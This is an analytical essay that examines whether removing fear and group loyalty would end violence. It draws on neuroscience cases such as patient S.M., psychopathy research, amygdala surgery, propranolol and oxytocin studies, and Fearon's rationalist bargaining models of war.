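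The claim that moral anger is only fear or loyalty in another form can be tested only if its defenders say in advance what fear and loyalty would predict. If fear is necessary, people should stop attacking when the other person cannot hurt them. That was nearly true in the first preemptive strike experiment, but not of the people who said they would break a stranger's thumb. If loyalty is necessary, people should punish an offence against their own group but ignore the same offence against strangers. An experimenter could test both predictions together by varying whether the offender is still dangerous and which group the victim belongs to. If people still paid to hurt a harmless offender who had wronged a stranger, defenders would have to give up the claim.

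## What happens when fear or group bias is reduced

Nobody has taken fear or group bias away from thousands of people and counted how many still attacked anyone, which would be the most direct test of whether removing them would end violence. But brain damage has left a few people with almost no fear, others seem to have little fear by temperament, and doctors and psychologists have tried to weaken aggression and prejudice with surgery and drugs. This evidence is hard to interpret, partly because less fear could lead to either less violence or more.

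### Fear as a restraint

Hobbes thought that fear keeps people from trying to dominate each other. The hawk-dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced to study fights between animals, shows how this could work. Two players want the same prize, and each either fights for it or gives way. Suppose the prize is worth 4 units and an injury subtracts 10.

- If both fight, one wins 4 and the other loses 10, so each loses 3 on average.
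- If only one fights, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing.
- If neither fights, they share the prize and get 2 each.

If a share *p* of the players fight, a fighter gets −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) on average, and a player who gives way gets 2(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 0.4. If fewer players fought, fighting would bring a higher average than giving way and more players would start, while if more fought, injuries would lead some to stop. The population therefore settles at 40 per cent fighters, and 16 per cent of meetings (0.4 × 0.4) turn into fights.

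Now suppose the players become less fearful and feel an injury as if it cost 5 units, although it still costs 10.

| | Players feel the full cost | Players feel half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Players who fight | 40% | 80% |
| Meetings that turn into fights | 16% | 64% |
| Average real result for each player | +1.2 units | −1.2 units |

Fights become four times as common, and the average player is now worse off for meeting anyone. The numbers are invented, so the example illustrates how fear can restrain people but doesn't measure how much it does.

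The same loss of fear has the opposite effect in the preemptive strike game. With the 2013 payoffs, a player who cares only about average winnings should attack when the chance of being attacked is above 18 per cent. A player who gives the 1,000-yen loss only half its weight should hold back until the chance is above 33 per cent (200/600). Less fear of injury therefore makes people more willing to fight for a prize but less likely to strike first when they expect an attack. Whether it would reduce violence overall depends on how many real fights resemble each game, which nobody has counted.

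### Patient S.M.

The best-known person without normal fear is a woman known as S.M. A rare illness, Urbach-Wiethe disease, damaged the amygdala on both sides of her brain. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes attempts to frighten her. In a pet shop, she held a snake for more than three minutes and asked 15 times to touch one of the larger snakes, although an employee kept warning her that they could bite. In a haunted house, she led the way and scared one of the actors by poking the actor in the head.

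For three months, S.M. rated her emotions three times a day on a handheld computer. She consistently gave fear the lowest possible rating but reported every other basic emotion, including anger. She has no criminal convictions but has been the victim of many crimes, including holdups at knifepoint and at gunpoint and an act of domestic violence that nearly killed her.

Her clean record shows that someone can have very little fear without becoming a criminal. But it provides almost no evidence that losing fear makes people peaceful, because most women who feel ordinary fear have never committed a violent crime either.

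S.M.'s case also suggests that in some people, expecting harm has little effect on behavior without the emotion of fear, although a calm householder may fit a lock because she expects burglars. S.M. told the researchers that she hated snakes and tried to avoid them, and she knew that other people would find the films they showed her frightening. Yet she tried to touch a tarantula even though she knew it was dangerous.

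S.M. still feels some fear, however. *Extreme fear experienced without the amygdala* (Jarrett, 2013) reports that she grabbed at the mask and cried for help when she inhaled carbon dioxide. In *Patient SM*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett adds that S.M. avoids breaking the law for fear of getting into trouble, although S.M. herself calls this worry rather than fear. Barrett also notes that S.M.'s brain has abnormalities outside the amygdala, so her behaviour may have causes besides a lack of fear. The fear she still has may also help keep her out of trouble.

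### Psychopathy and the low-fear theory

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves manipulation, callousness and reckless antisocial behaviour. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley listed a lack of nervousness among its features, and the psychologist David Lykken tested this idea in 1957. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal*, a 2025 study, describes how he sounded a buzzer before giving people an electric shock and found that psychopathic participants sweated less while they waited. Lykken's low-fear theory holds that a weak response to threats helps to explain psychopathy. For example, a boy who doesn't dread punishment may not learn to avoid the behaviour that leads to it.

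*What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* argues for the theory by comparing psychopaths with people who have amygdala damage. Both groups startle less when threatened, learn less from unpleasant experiences and have trouble recognising fear in other people's faces. But S.M. has several of these deficits and no criminal record, so the deficits alone do not seem to make someone a criminal.

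Hoppenbrouwers and colleagues reviewed and combined the results of earlier studies in *Parsing Fear* (2016), and found that most researchers had used "fear" for several different things. They found evidence that psychopathic people are worse at detecting threats and respond to them less, but much weaker evidence that they feel less fear. A man who doesn't notice a policeman watching him may behave as recklessly as one who notices and doesn't care.

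*Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (2019) looked separately at the antisocial and impulsive behaviour in psychopathy, which is the part closest to violence. Across nine studies of 801 male offenders, this behaviour had almost no relationship with bodily responses to threat (r = −0.005). But all of these men were offenders, so the result cannot show whether low fear helps make people offend in the first place.

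Other results fit the theory even less well. In *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning*, primary psychopaths, the type with little anxiety, learned to fear a warning signal as readily as a comparison group did. *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* (2024) found no specific problem with fearful faces in 21 psychopathic offenders, though a study that small could miss a modest one. The 2025 study that describes Lykken's experiment links psychopathic traits to enjoying fear, which would be surprising if people with those traits felt no fear.

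A study from the same year, *Electrodermal reactivity in an aversive countdown task*, measured low fear in children by how little they sweated while waiting for something unpleasant and by how bold their parents thought they were. One measure predicted aggressive misbehaviour and the other non-aggressive misbehaviour, so researchers who choose different measures of fear may reach different conclusions about violence.

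Even a clear link between psychopathy and violence would not isolate the effect of low fear. A psychopath who robs an old man may lack pity as well as fear, and the lack of pity alone might explain the robbery. *The risks of unconcern*, a 2024 review of the harms of low sensitivity to threat, notes that many presumably law-abiding people have high levels of the same low-fear traits. Low fear in a person who cares about others may lead to mountaineering or firefighting instead of violence.

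### Heart rate and violent crime

Sweden used to measure the heart rate of nearly every young man before military service, so its records include men who never came before a court, whom studies of offenders leave out. Latvala, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2015), in *A Longitudinal study of resting heart rate and violent criminality*, compared these measurements with the criminal records of 710,264 men over periods of up to 35.7 years. According to MDLinx's *Low resting heart rate in men tied to increased violent criminality*, men with resting heart rates of 60 beats a minute or lower were 39 per cent more likely to be convicted of a violent crime than men with rates of 83 or higher.

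Later studies found similar patterns. *Low autonomic arousal as a risk factor for reoffending* reports that among 407,533 Swedish men who already had a conviction, those with low resting heart rates had a 23 per cent higher risk of a later conviction for a violent crime. *Lower autonomic arousal as a risk factor for criminal offending* (2024) found that among women who had enlisted, those with low heart rates had a 35 per cent higher risk of any conviction. *Low resting heart rate is associated with violence in late adolescence* (Murray, Hallal and colleagues, 2016) found a link with violence among 3,618 young people in Brazil, so the link is not limited to Sweden.

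These studies are much larger than anything on S.M. or psychopathy, but a low resting heart rate is a poor measure of fearlessness. Karolinska Institutet (2015), the Swedish medical university, gives two common explanations. People with low heart rates may respond less to threats, or they may be chronically under-aroused and seek excitement. A young man who steals a car for excitement may still feel fear, and may even enjoy it.

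The pattern of crimes fits a general willingness to take risks at least as well as a readiness to attack. The men with the slowest heart rates also had a 25 per cent higher risk of conviction for non-violent crimes, including traffic and drug offences. The records include only people the police caught, and reckless offenders may be easier to catch than nervous ones.

Still, all of this evidence fits poorly with step 4 of the removal claim. If fear's main effect were to make people violent, men with signs of low fear should have committed fewer violent crimes than others, unless another trait linked to a low resting heart rate outweighed the benefit of low fear. They committed somewhat more. However, Latvala told the news service HealthDay that the vast majority of men with low resting heart rates commit no crimes (CBS News, *Low resting heart rate tied to criminal behavior in men*).

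### Operating on the amygdala

Surgery lets researchers compare the same person before and after the change. In the 1960s the Japanese neurosurgeon Hirotaro Narabayashi began treating severely aggressive patients by destroying part of the amygdala, an operation called amygdalotomy. He and his colleagues reported a marked improvement in 85 per cent of their first 60 patients. They followed only 40 of them for longer, and about 27 of these (67 per cent) were still better after roughly three years.

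*The amygdala as a therapeutic target for aggressive and disruptive behaviors* (Salcedo-Moreno, Peralta-Pizza and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 studies of 1,033 patients who had surgery to damage the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. Behaviour improved in about 70 per cent of them. The operation seems to have made violent people calmer, which gives some support to step 1, but the studies had no comparison group of patients who did not have it, and several surgeons judged success with scales they had invented themselves. Most of the work is more than 30 years old, and Salcedo-Moreno and colleagues conclude that doctors cannot yet recommend the operation.

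The patients also differed greatly from most people who commit violence. Many had epilepsy, intellectual disabilities or brain damage from infections, and their attacks were mostly sudden outbursts. Some may have improved because they had fewer seizures. *Deep brain stimulation of the basolateral amygdala* cites a report on two patients whose bodies reacted less strongly to stressful events after surgery. That change could have reduced anger as much as fear. These studies give no evidence that the operation would prevent planned violence, such as a gang murder.

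The history of the operation is also a warning about who decides which behaviour to remove. Surgeons first offered it to aggressive patients with epilepsy or abnormal brain activity, and later to people with "intractable aggression" more generally. Some patients were five or younger. The problems surgeons reported included hyperactivity, rebellion and a tendency to wander, although a child who disobeys or wanders off is not violent. A young child or a severely disabled adult also could not give meaningful consent to the operation.

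Such operations became much rarer in the 1980s as drug treatment spread. *From lobotomy to connectomics*, a 2026 review, reports that the older operations had variable and often poorly documented results. It also describes renewed interest in deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes and does not destroy tissue, for a small number of patients with extreme aggression. Ethical and legal standards are now much stricter.

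### Propranolol and racial bias

Attempts to reduce group bias have been milder. Propranolol is a heart drug that blocks some of the effects of noradrenaline, a chemical that raises arousal. In 2012 Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues reported that a single dose significantly reduced racial bias on the Implicit Association Test. This test times people as they sort faces and words by pressing keys. Being slower when black faces share a key with good words than when they share one with bad words counts as bias against black people.

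The drug did not change explicit prejudice, the attitudes that participants said they held. The follow-up study *β-Adrenoceptor blockade modulates fusiform gyrus activity to black versus white faces* found that the drug also changed activity in a brain region that responds to faces. The experiments suggest that arousal contributes to some automatic reactions to other groups, and so is a component of both fear and tribalism.

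Sorting words is very different from committing violence, however. *Noradrenaline effects on social behaviour, intergroup relations, and moral decisions* reports that implicit and explicit attitudes to other groups usually correlate at below 0.15, so each accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the other. A militiaman who has decided that the family next door are enemies can shoot them without having a split-second reaction to their faces.

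Bias can also be reduced without a drug. *A video intervention reduces racial bias* (Wang and Zak, 2026) tested a film about the harm that bias does to African Americans on 1,097 American adults. Those who watched it showed less bias than those who watched a neutral film. This study, too, measured attitudes and behaviour in a research setting, not violence.

### Oxytocin and loyalty

Oxytocin is a hormone involved in social bonds. In a well-known experiment, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues found that people who had inhaled it trusted strangers with more money. According to *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag*, Carsten De Dreu and colleagues then found that it increased trust and cooperation within a group, but also defensive aggression towards competing groups. Most of the bias came from favouring insiders rather than disparaging outsiders.

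If that were reliable, it would be some of the best evidence that the same chemistry supports care and conflict, much as war may have spread altruism and hostility together. But the basic finding about trust has not held up. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* reports that six studies had failed to reproduce it by 2015. Kosfeld's senior colleague then joined a team that ran a large experiment with a plan published in advance. In 2020 the team concluded that nobody could still endorse the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust.

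Another experiment measured trust by whether people sealed an envelope containing private information about themselves. Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues repeated it twice in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (2015) and could rule out a large effect of oxytocin, but not a small one.

Studies of oxytocin and group bias have had mixed results. Terris, Beavin and colleagues (2018), in *Endogenous Oxytocin Release Eliminates In-Group Bias in Monetary Transfers With Perspective-Taking*, measured oxytocin in the blood of 399 people. Those whose own levels rose offered outsiders as much as insiders in one bargaining game, but still showed some bias when giving money away. *The effects of intranasal oxytocin on black participants' responses* offers early evidence that oxytocin may increase trust after acceptance by another group and worsen reactions to rejection. Cherki, Winter and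 colleagues (2024), in *Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism*, link oxytocin's effects on loyalty and hostility to changes in testosterone.

Oxytocin may strengthen whatever a person already feels about a situation, or many of the published effects may be chance results from small samples. Either way, nobody can currently use it to increase or decrease group loyalty.

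### The dispute over moral enhancement

Philosophers have argued about whether people should use such methods if they ever work. In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) defines the term as a change that a person can reasonably expect to give her better motives overall. He focuses on "counter-moral emotions", which are bad motives or interfere with good ones. His examples are a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse to violent aggression.

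Douglas argues that it would probably be permissible for a man who would otherwise have bad motives to take a pill that improves them. He makes the case deliberately easy by assuming that the man chooses freely, takes the pill for the best reasons and suffers no side effects. The usual objection to enhancing healthy people is that it would harm others. For example, a student who takes a drug to improve her memory may beat another student to a job. Douglas replies that this objection fails here because better motives usually benefit other people.

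Douglas's proposal is much more modest than the removal claim. He proposes to weaken particular emotions in some people, and he accepts that aggression can be a good motive, as when someone sees a stranger being attacked in the street. He also doesn't claim that better motives necessarily lead to better actions.

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human moral psychology suited small communities with simple weapons, and has become dangerous now that a few people can kill millions. They also cite research suggesting that people automatically register the race of everyone they meet, as a by-product of a mental system for detecting alliances. If bias starts that early in perception, persuasion alone may not remove it.

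John Harris rejects this argument in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. He reasons that registering race cannot be that powerful if everyone does it but only a minority are virulent racists. Education, public disapproval and knowledge have greatly reduced racism in the past hundred years without directly altering anyone's brain. He thinks people should recognise their prejudices, learn to be ashamed of them and avoid acting on them. He also worries that making people unable to do wrong would take away their freedom to choose what is right.

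Much of the disagreement is about what prejudice is. Harris thinks racial aversion differs from an aversion to spiders because it usually rests on false beliefs, which evidence can correct. In his reply, *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Douglas defends the possibility of weakening racial aversion directly. Propranolol changed people's automatic reactions, as Douglas would hope, but not their stated attitudes, as Harris would expect.

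Harris's historical argument is strong evidence that education can work, but it doesn't show that education is enough. England's long decline in murder supports a similar point about violence. Douglas can also support using both education and drugs. Someone who sincerely rejects racism but still flinches when a black man sits down beside him might benefit from both.

It would also be hard to know whether an enhancement had worked. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes Nicholas Agar's warning that people do not agree on which mental processes are relevant to morality. Some of the amygdala surgeons, for example, counted obedience as an improvement.

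### Whether the fearless become prey

If a drug did reduce fear, the first people to take it would still live among neighbours who had not. Hobbes warned that a man who disarms alone makes himself prey, and this might apply to them. The hawk-dove game suggests that whether it does depends on exactly what the drug takes away from them.

In the original population, where 40 per cent fight, a man who always gives way averages 1.2 units per meeting, the same as everyone else. Once his neighbours learn that he never fights, they can all take the whole prize, leaving him with nothing. A man who has lost his fear of injury and always fights also averages 1.2 units at first. But once his neighbours know about him, they do better by giving way (0) than by fighting him (−3), so he gets 4 every time. Losing his fear could therefore make him a bully, at least while few others are like him.

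Feinstein and colleagues say that S.M., by contrast, has great difficulty noticing danger and learning to avoid it, and that this has probably contributed to the attacks on her. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* reports that people with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain reliably rate strangers as more approachable and trustworthy than other people do. Someone who has no false alarms about strangers also misses real threats, and is easier to rob when she trusts a man whom everyone else avoids.

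Her neighbourhood matters as well, because it is poor and has a lot of crime. *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* describes twin sisters in Germany with similar damage, neither of whom met the criteria for any psychiatric disorder. Three women are far too few to show how often people without fear become victims. The Swedish records are a little more helpful. Lennon (2020) reports that men with slow heart rates were also more likely to need treatment for assaults or to die from them, though some of those men may have started the fights.

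A person without fear depends more than other people do on police, friends and good locks, which can replace only some of the protection that fear provides.

### Whether care for one's own would go too

Giving up group loyalty alone carries a similar risk. Suppose raiders threaten a village of 100 households, and each person who helps guard it loses 1 unit of working time but saves the village 5 units. A guard's own household saves only 0.05 units (5/100), so a villager who cares only about her own household stays at home. If everyone reasons that way, nobody guards the village, although every household would be 4 units better off if each sent one guard. Loyal villagers stand guard because they also count the gains to their neighbours.

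Villagers without group bias would also guard their village if they cared about everyone equally and expected guarding to deter the raiders rather than just send them to the next village. The danger comes from losing concern for other people, and people can lose favouritism without losing that concern.

Someone who gives insiders 60 yen and outsiders 50 could stop favouring insiders by raising the outsiders to 60 or by cutting the insiders to 50. Both changes remove the bias, but the second leaves insiders poorer and outsiders no better off. Most of the favouritism in Balliet and colleagues' review was extra help for insiders, so a drug that simply weakened it might reduce kindness much more than harm.

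Treating fear by damaging the amygdala seems to risk making favouritism worse. *The Amygdala and Politics*, a 2026 review, cites research on people with damage to the basolateral part of the amygdala. They were less generous than healthy people, and their generosity fell more steeply as the other person became more socially distant.

Treating everyone like an insider is kinder but soon becomes impossible. A mother who spends two hours every evening with her daughter cannot do the same for each of the 5,000 children in her town. If she divided those two hours equally among them, each child would get less than a second and a half.

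## Why reasoning agents without these drives can still fight

Two people who feel no fear, belong to no group and have no urge to hoard may still want the same field. Both would lose something by fighting over it, so if they reason well, they should look for a way to share it that leaves each better off than a fight would. If they could always find such an arrangement and keep to it, the removal claim would be true of them, even though they wanted the same field.

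In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked how war can break out between states whose leaders reason well and consider the losses it would bring. His model treats each state as a single person, so it applies equally well to two gangs or two households.

### Deals that both sides prefer to war

A and B both want a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p* and B with probability 1 − *p*. Fighting also reduces A's winnings by *a* and B's by *b*, whoever wins. Both sides care only about their average winnings.

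- War gives A an average of *p* − *a*, so A prefers any deal in which its share is larger than that.
- War gives B an average of 1 − *p* − *b*, so B prefers any deal that leaves it more than that. This means that A's share must be smaller than *p* + *b*.

Both sides therefore prefer a deal to war whenever A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The width of this range is *a* + *b*, the total cost of the war, so such deals exist whenever fighting costs something. Making A stronger moves the range but does not eliminate it.

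In Fearon's example, the prize is $100, each side has an even chance of winning, and war costs each side $20. War is therefore worth $30 to each (0.5 × 100 − 20). Both would do better by splitting the prize equally, or even by splitting it $31 to $69.

Several familiar explanations of war don't account for its waste. Greed alone is not enough, because two completely selfish sides would rather share $100 than fight and lose $40 of it. The lack of a world government explains why nothing stops states from fighting, but not why they would choose to fight.

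Fearon makes a similar complaint about the security dilemma. In the valley where two villages buy rifles after the police disappear, if the first village knows that its rifles will provoke an attack, the dilemma doesn't explain why it doesn't offer a deal instead. If it doesn't know, the dilemma doesn't explain why the villages can't talk and clear up the mistake. The two main answers Fearon accepts are that each side knows things the other doesn't and has a reason to lie about them, and that neither can trust the other to keep a deal.

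### Private information and bluffing

If both sides in the $100 example were certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split could satisfy both. Fearon argues that perfectly rational agents with the same information should agree about who is likely to win, so they can disagree only if they have private information, such as a secret plan of attack or better knowledge of their own troops.

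Even if two sides agree about who would win a war, they may not know how much the other minds fighting. In an example with invented numbers, A and B both want the same $100. A makes a single demand, and B must accept it or fight. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the $100. War costs A $20 and B either $5 or $40, with equal probability, and only B knows which. B accepts if fighting would leave it no better off.

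| A's demand | If war costs B $5 | If war costs B $40 | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55 | B accepts and A gets $55 | B accepts and A gets $55 | $55 |
| $90 | B fights and A averages $30 | B accepts and A gets $90 | $60 |

A does best on average by demanding $90, although this leads to war half the time. A calm negotiator who didn't dislike B would make the same demand.

If war would cost B only $5, B wants to tell A that. But a B that would lose $40 has just as much reason to claim it would lose only $5, because it would keep $45 instead of $10 if A believed the claim. A therefore learns nothing from what B says.

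Shortly before the First World War, on 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia would have had reason to threaten war whether or not it meant to fight.

A side can make its threats more believable by doing something that would be too great a sacrifice if it were bluffing. A state that publicly calls up its army shows that it is serious but also makes it harder to back down. Fearon points out that such signals can therefore increase the risk of war.

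A state can also lose a military advantage by proving that it has one. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about the forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Announcing this would not have convinced the Russians, who had no reason to believe it, and explaining its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

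Private information explains the start of a war better than its length. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Fighters usually know a good deal about each other's strength and determination after the first few years. In the standard models of private information, a state that knows exactly what its opponent wants would rather grant it than fight. Powell argues that Britain, however, went to war in 1939 after its leaders had become more certain of what Hitler wanted and were unwilling to give it to him.

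### When striking first pays

In a commitment problem, both sides would prefer a deal to a fight, but at least one cannot trust the other to keep the deal. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave the other alone than face him in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot.

The $100 example can show this too. War still costs each side $20, but now whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.75 (this figure is not Fearon's). Striking first is worth $55 (0.75 × 100 − 20), so a deal must give each side at least $55 to leave it no reason to attack. The two shares would total at least $110, but there is only $100 to divide.

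If the two sides agree to take $50 each, they face these average results:

| | The other side waits | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | $50 | $5 |
| **Strike** | $55 | $30 |

Striking is better for each side whatever the other does. If both strike, they have even chances again and each averages $30, although both would prefer the $50 they had agreed on. They know everything about each other's strength and wishes, neither is angry or frightened, and they don't belong to different groups in any sense that matters to them.

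The problem arises only when the advantage of striking first is worth more than the total cost of war. In this example, striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, which is worth $50, while war costs the two sides $40 between them. If striking first gave a 0.65 chance of winning instead, the advantage would be worth only $30. Striking first would then be worth $45 to either side, so peace could last under any split that gave each at least that much.

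Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often rules out every lasting deal. European leaders in 1914 greatly overrated the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thinks such an advantage usually makes war more likely by leaving fewer deals that can last. In the example, either side could accept as little as $30 when there is no advantage to attacking first, but each needs at least $45 when attacking first gives it a 0.65 probability of winning. With fewer acceptable deals, a small misjudgement about what the other side will accept is more likely to lead to war.

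Repeated dealings do not solve the gunslingers' problem. They can discourage a shopkeeper from cheating a customer, because she may take her business elsewhere next month, but a gunslinger who kills his opponent has no future dealings with him to lose.

### When one side is getting stronger

A weaker side may also be unable to commit to behaving well once it is strong. Suppose A and B share a river crossing that brings in $100 in tolls this year and $100 next year. The winner of a war takes all the remaining tolls, and war costs each side $20. A would have a 10% chance of winning this year but an 80% chance next year.

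- If B attacks now, it averages $160 (0.9 × 200 − 20).
- If B waits, A can let it have all of this year's $100. But next year A could average $60 by fighting (0.8 × 100 − 20), so it will not settle for less. That leaves B at most $40, or $140 over the two years.

B therefore attacks. A gains nothing on average from fighting now (0.1 × 200 − 20), so A would promise B $70 of next year's tolls to prevent the war. Both would be better off if A kept the promise, but B can see that A would have no reason to.

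A declining side starts a preventive war before its rival grows stronger. Fearon stresses that the declining side need not expect an attack. It goes to war to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept once its rival is stronger. In 1914, German leaders worried that Russia's growing army would let it put more pressure on Austria in the Balkans. Russia could not credibly promise to hold back once it was stronger. Fearon does not think this was enough to cause the war, but it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

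*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) presents a model in which a long future together can discourage cooperation when bargaining strength is changing, contrary to what people often expect. In the river example, if there is a 50 per cent chance that the crossing will still earn anything next year, B averages $115 by attacking and can get up to $120 by waiting, so A can buy peace. If the chance is above 60 per cent, A cannot offer enough to prevent an attack.

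The same difficulty arises when the thing in dispute would make whoever holds it stronger. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. One of Finland's main reasons for refusing was that it expected him to use them to press for more. The refusal led to a war that, in Fearon's view, both sides clearly wished to avoid.

Powell shows that in all these cases, war follows when the value of fighting is about to rise for one side by more than peace would save. At the river crossing, the value of fighting rises for A from nothing to $60, while avoiding war saves only $40. In the first-strike case, a side that decides to talk gives the other a chance to strike first, so power shifts at that moment. Handing over land is dangerous if it changes the odds suddenly, as a mountain pass might. In one version of Powell's model, where war destroys a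 fifth of what the sides are fighting over, the land must raise one side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain, and most hills would not raise it that much.

Powell adds that keeping the peace can itself be expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, wondering whether the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might oblige the United States to start a war at the best moment it could choose. A government can reason this way even when it fully expects deterrence to work, because winning a war might save it decades of spending on weapons.

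### Prizes that cannot be divided

Fearon's model assumes that the sides can split the prize however they like. Some prizes, such as a throne, can't be divided, and Fearon accepts that this could in principle lead to war if each side would rather fight than let the other have the prize. He thinks it rarely does, because one side can pay the other to give up its claim or concede something else in return. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. The sides can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out building contracts. When states can't make such arrangements, Fearon thinks the cause is more often domestic politics than the prize itself. Few publics, for instance, would accept rival kings taking turns on the throne.

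Powell argues that even when a prize can't be divided, a better deal than war is always possible. If a crown is worth $100 to each of two princes, and a war would cost each $20 and give each an even chance of winning, they could toss a coin for it instead. Each would have the same chance of getting the crown and save $20. But the loser would still have his army, and he may prefer an even chance of winning a war to the certainty of having no crown. Powell therefore treats indivisible goods as another commitment problem.

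This argument is convincing for reasoners who care only about outcomes, but less so for people who treat land as sacred. The settlers and refugees who grew angrier when researchers offered them money for a compromise would probably also refuse to toss a coin for Jerusalem, since to them agreeing to the toss could itself be a betrayal. Moral conviction can thus rule out deals that both sides would otherwise prefer to war, but it plays no part in the first-strike or river examples.

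### Testing the model in the laboratory

Real wars are a poor test of these explanations, because states with a shifting balance of power may also have a long history of hatred. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, designed laboratory experiments to separate the effects of private information and commitment problems. He compared how often people ended up in conflict with and without a commitment problem. He also compared bargaining with and without private information while power was shifting.

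The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, while private information made no significant difference. This fits Powell's suspicion that researchers have relied too heavily on private information to explain war, but it does not show that private information never causes conflict. Shifting power may already have given people so much reason to fight that private information added little. It might matter more between rivals whose strength is stable.

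In the experiments, similar people fought more when a deal was harder to trust, as the model predicts for agents with no emotions. But the participants had ordinary human emotions, so the results are not direct evidence of what an agent without fear or group loyalty would do. The participants were also bargaining over money rather than lives.

Quek therefore compared his experimental findings with Japan's decision to go to war with the United States in 1941. Japan was running short of oil under an American embargo while the United States was building more ships, so waiting would have left Japan weaker. Quek considers this history consistent with his experiments. But Fearon lists the same decision among wars that people have blamed on miscalculation, because Japanese leaders misjudged how long the Americans would be willing to fight. Both explanations could be right, and a single case cannot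 show how much each contributed.

### Leaders who misjudge and hate

One objection is that real leaders, unlike A and B, believe their own propaganda, surround themselves with flatterers and hate their enemies. Fearon agrees that irrationality is important, and suggests that the limits of human reasoning may cause more disagreements about military strength than secrets do. If secrets were the main cause, leaders should lower their estimate of their own chances when an opponent refuses to back down, but Fearon knows of no clear case in which they did.

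If each side in the original $100 example hates the other enough to count the other's $20 loss as a $10 gain for itself, war is worth $40 to each instead of $30, so a deal must give both sides more than $40. Removing the hatred would make many more deals possible, so the removal claim is right that less hostility can make peace easier. But if people also lost their dread of war and felt its $20 cost as only $10, war would again be worth $40 to them, and those extra deals would disappear.

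Leaders may also escape the harm done by the wars they start. If two kings have even odds of winning a war over $100, and neither loses anything when his soldiers die, each values the war at $50, so an even split is the only deal neither would reject. Powell adds that winning a war can help the people in government stay in power. They may then prefer a large share of what the war leaves to a smaller share of a richer country. Rulers would have to be selfish to choose this way, but they wouldn't have to be frightened or tribal.

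The objection therefore limits what we can conclude from the model about step 1 of the removal claim, because a model cannot show how many wars had calm causes. It is a much weaker defense of step 3, the claim that an agent without the three drives would lack motives for violence. In the first-strike example, the extra $5 gives the agents a sufficient motive.

### Agents who want different things

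The model also assumes that A and B want different outcomes. If B were happy for A to have the whole $100, they would have nothing to fight over. A defender of the removal claim might say that Fearon built selfishness into his agents and so showed only that selfish agents can fight.

This is partly right, because how much the sides want the prize strongly affects whether they fight. In the first-strike example, an even split of any prize worth less than $80 would be safe, because striking first would gain too little to justify the $20 cost. Agents with modest wants would have fewer reasons to fight than agents who cared intensely about winning.

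Removing fear, tribalism and hoarding would still leave other strong desires. Two hospitals may each need the only supply of a drug for patients who will die this week without it. Their aims conflict even though each is only trying to save its own patients.

### Checking, promising and appointing an enforcer

A better objection is that good reasoners would foresee these problems and prevent them. They could inspect each other's weapons, sign contracts or appoint somebody to punish whoever attacked first.

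Inspection helps most with private information. If A could look at B's accounts and see that war would cost B only $5, A would demand $55 instead of $90, and B would accept. But an inspector can count rifles more easily than he can measure how much suffering a population would tolerate. Some facts also lose their value once the enemy knows them, as in Japan's case in 1904. Each side might agree to reveal its secrets if the other promised not to exploit them, but that promise would create another commitment problem. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, a paper on bargaining between strategic agents, calls resolving such failures "a fundamental open problem". Inspection alone also would not help in the first-strike and river examples, because A and B already know everything there.

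A contract works if a side would lose more than it gained by breaking it. In the first-strike example, each side could leave a deposit with a neutral neighbour and lose it by striking first or joining in an attack. With a deposit of $6, striking a side that waits would bring only $49, so peace could last if each expected the other to wait. But a side that expected an attack would still strike, because it would average $24 by striking and get $5 by waiting. Waiting would be the better choice in both cases only if the deposit were more than $25. If the winner of the war could also rob the neighbour, the deposit would not deter either side.

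Agents can sometimes change the situation so that they need less trust. Weapons that are better for defence than attack reduce the advantage of striking first. A rising side can also give up some of its future strength. If A could limit its chance of winning next year to 0.6, it would average only $40 by fighting then, so it could credibly leave B $60. That would bring B's total to $160, as much as B could get by attacking now. Fearon thinks European states used to do something similar when a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. This works only if the rising side cannot secretly reverse the limit on its strength.

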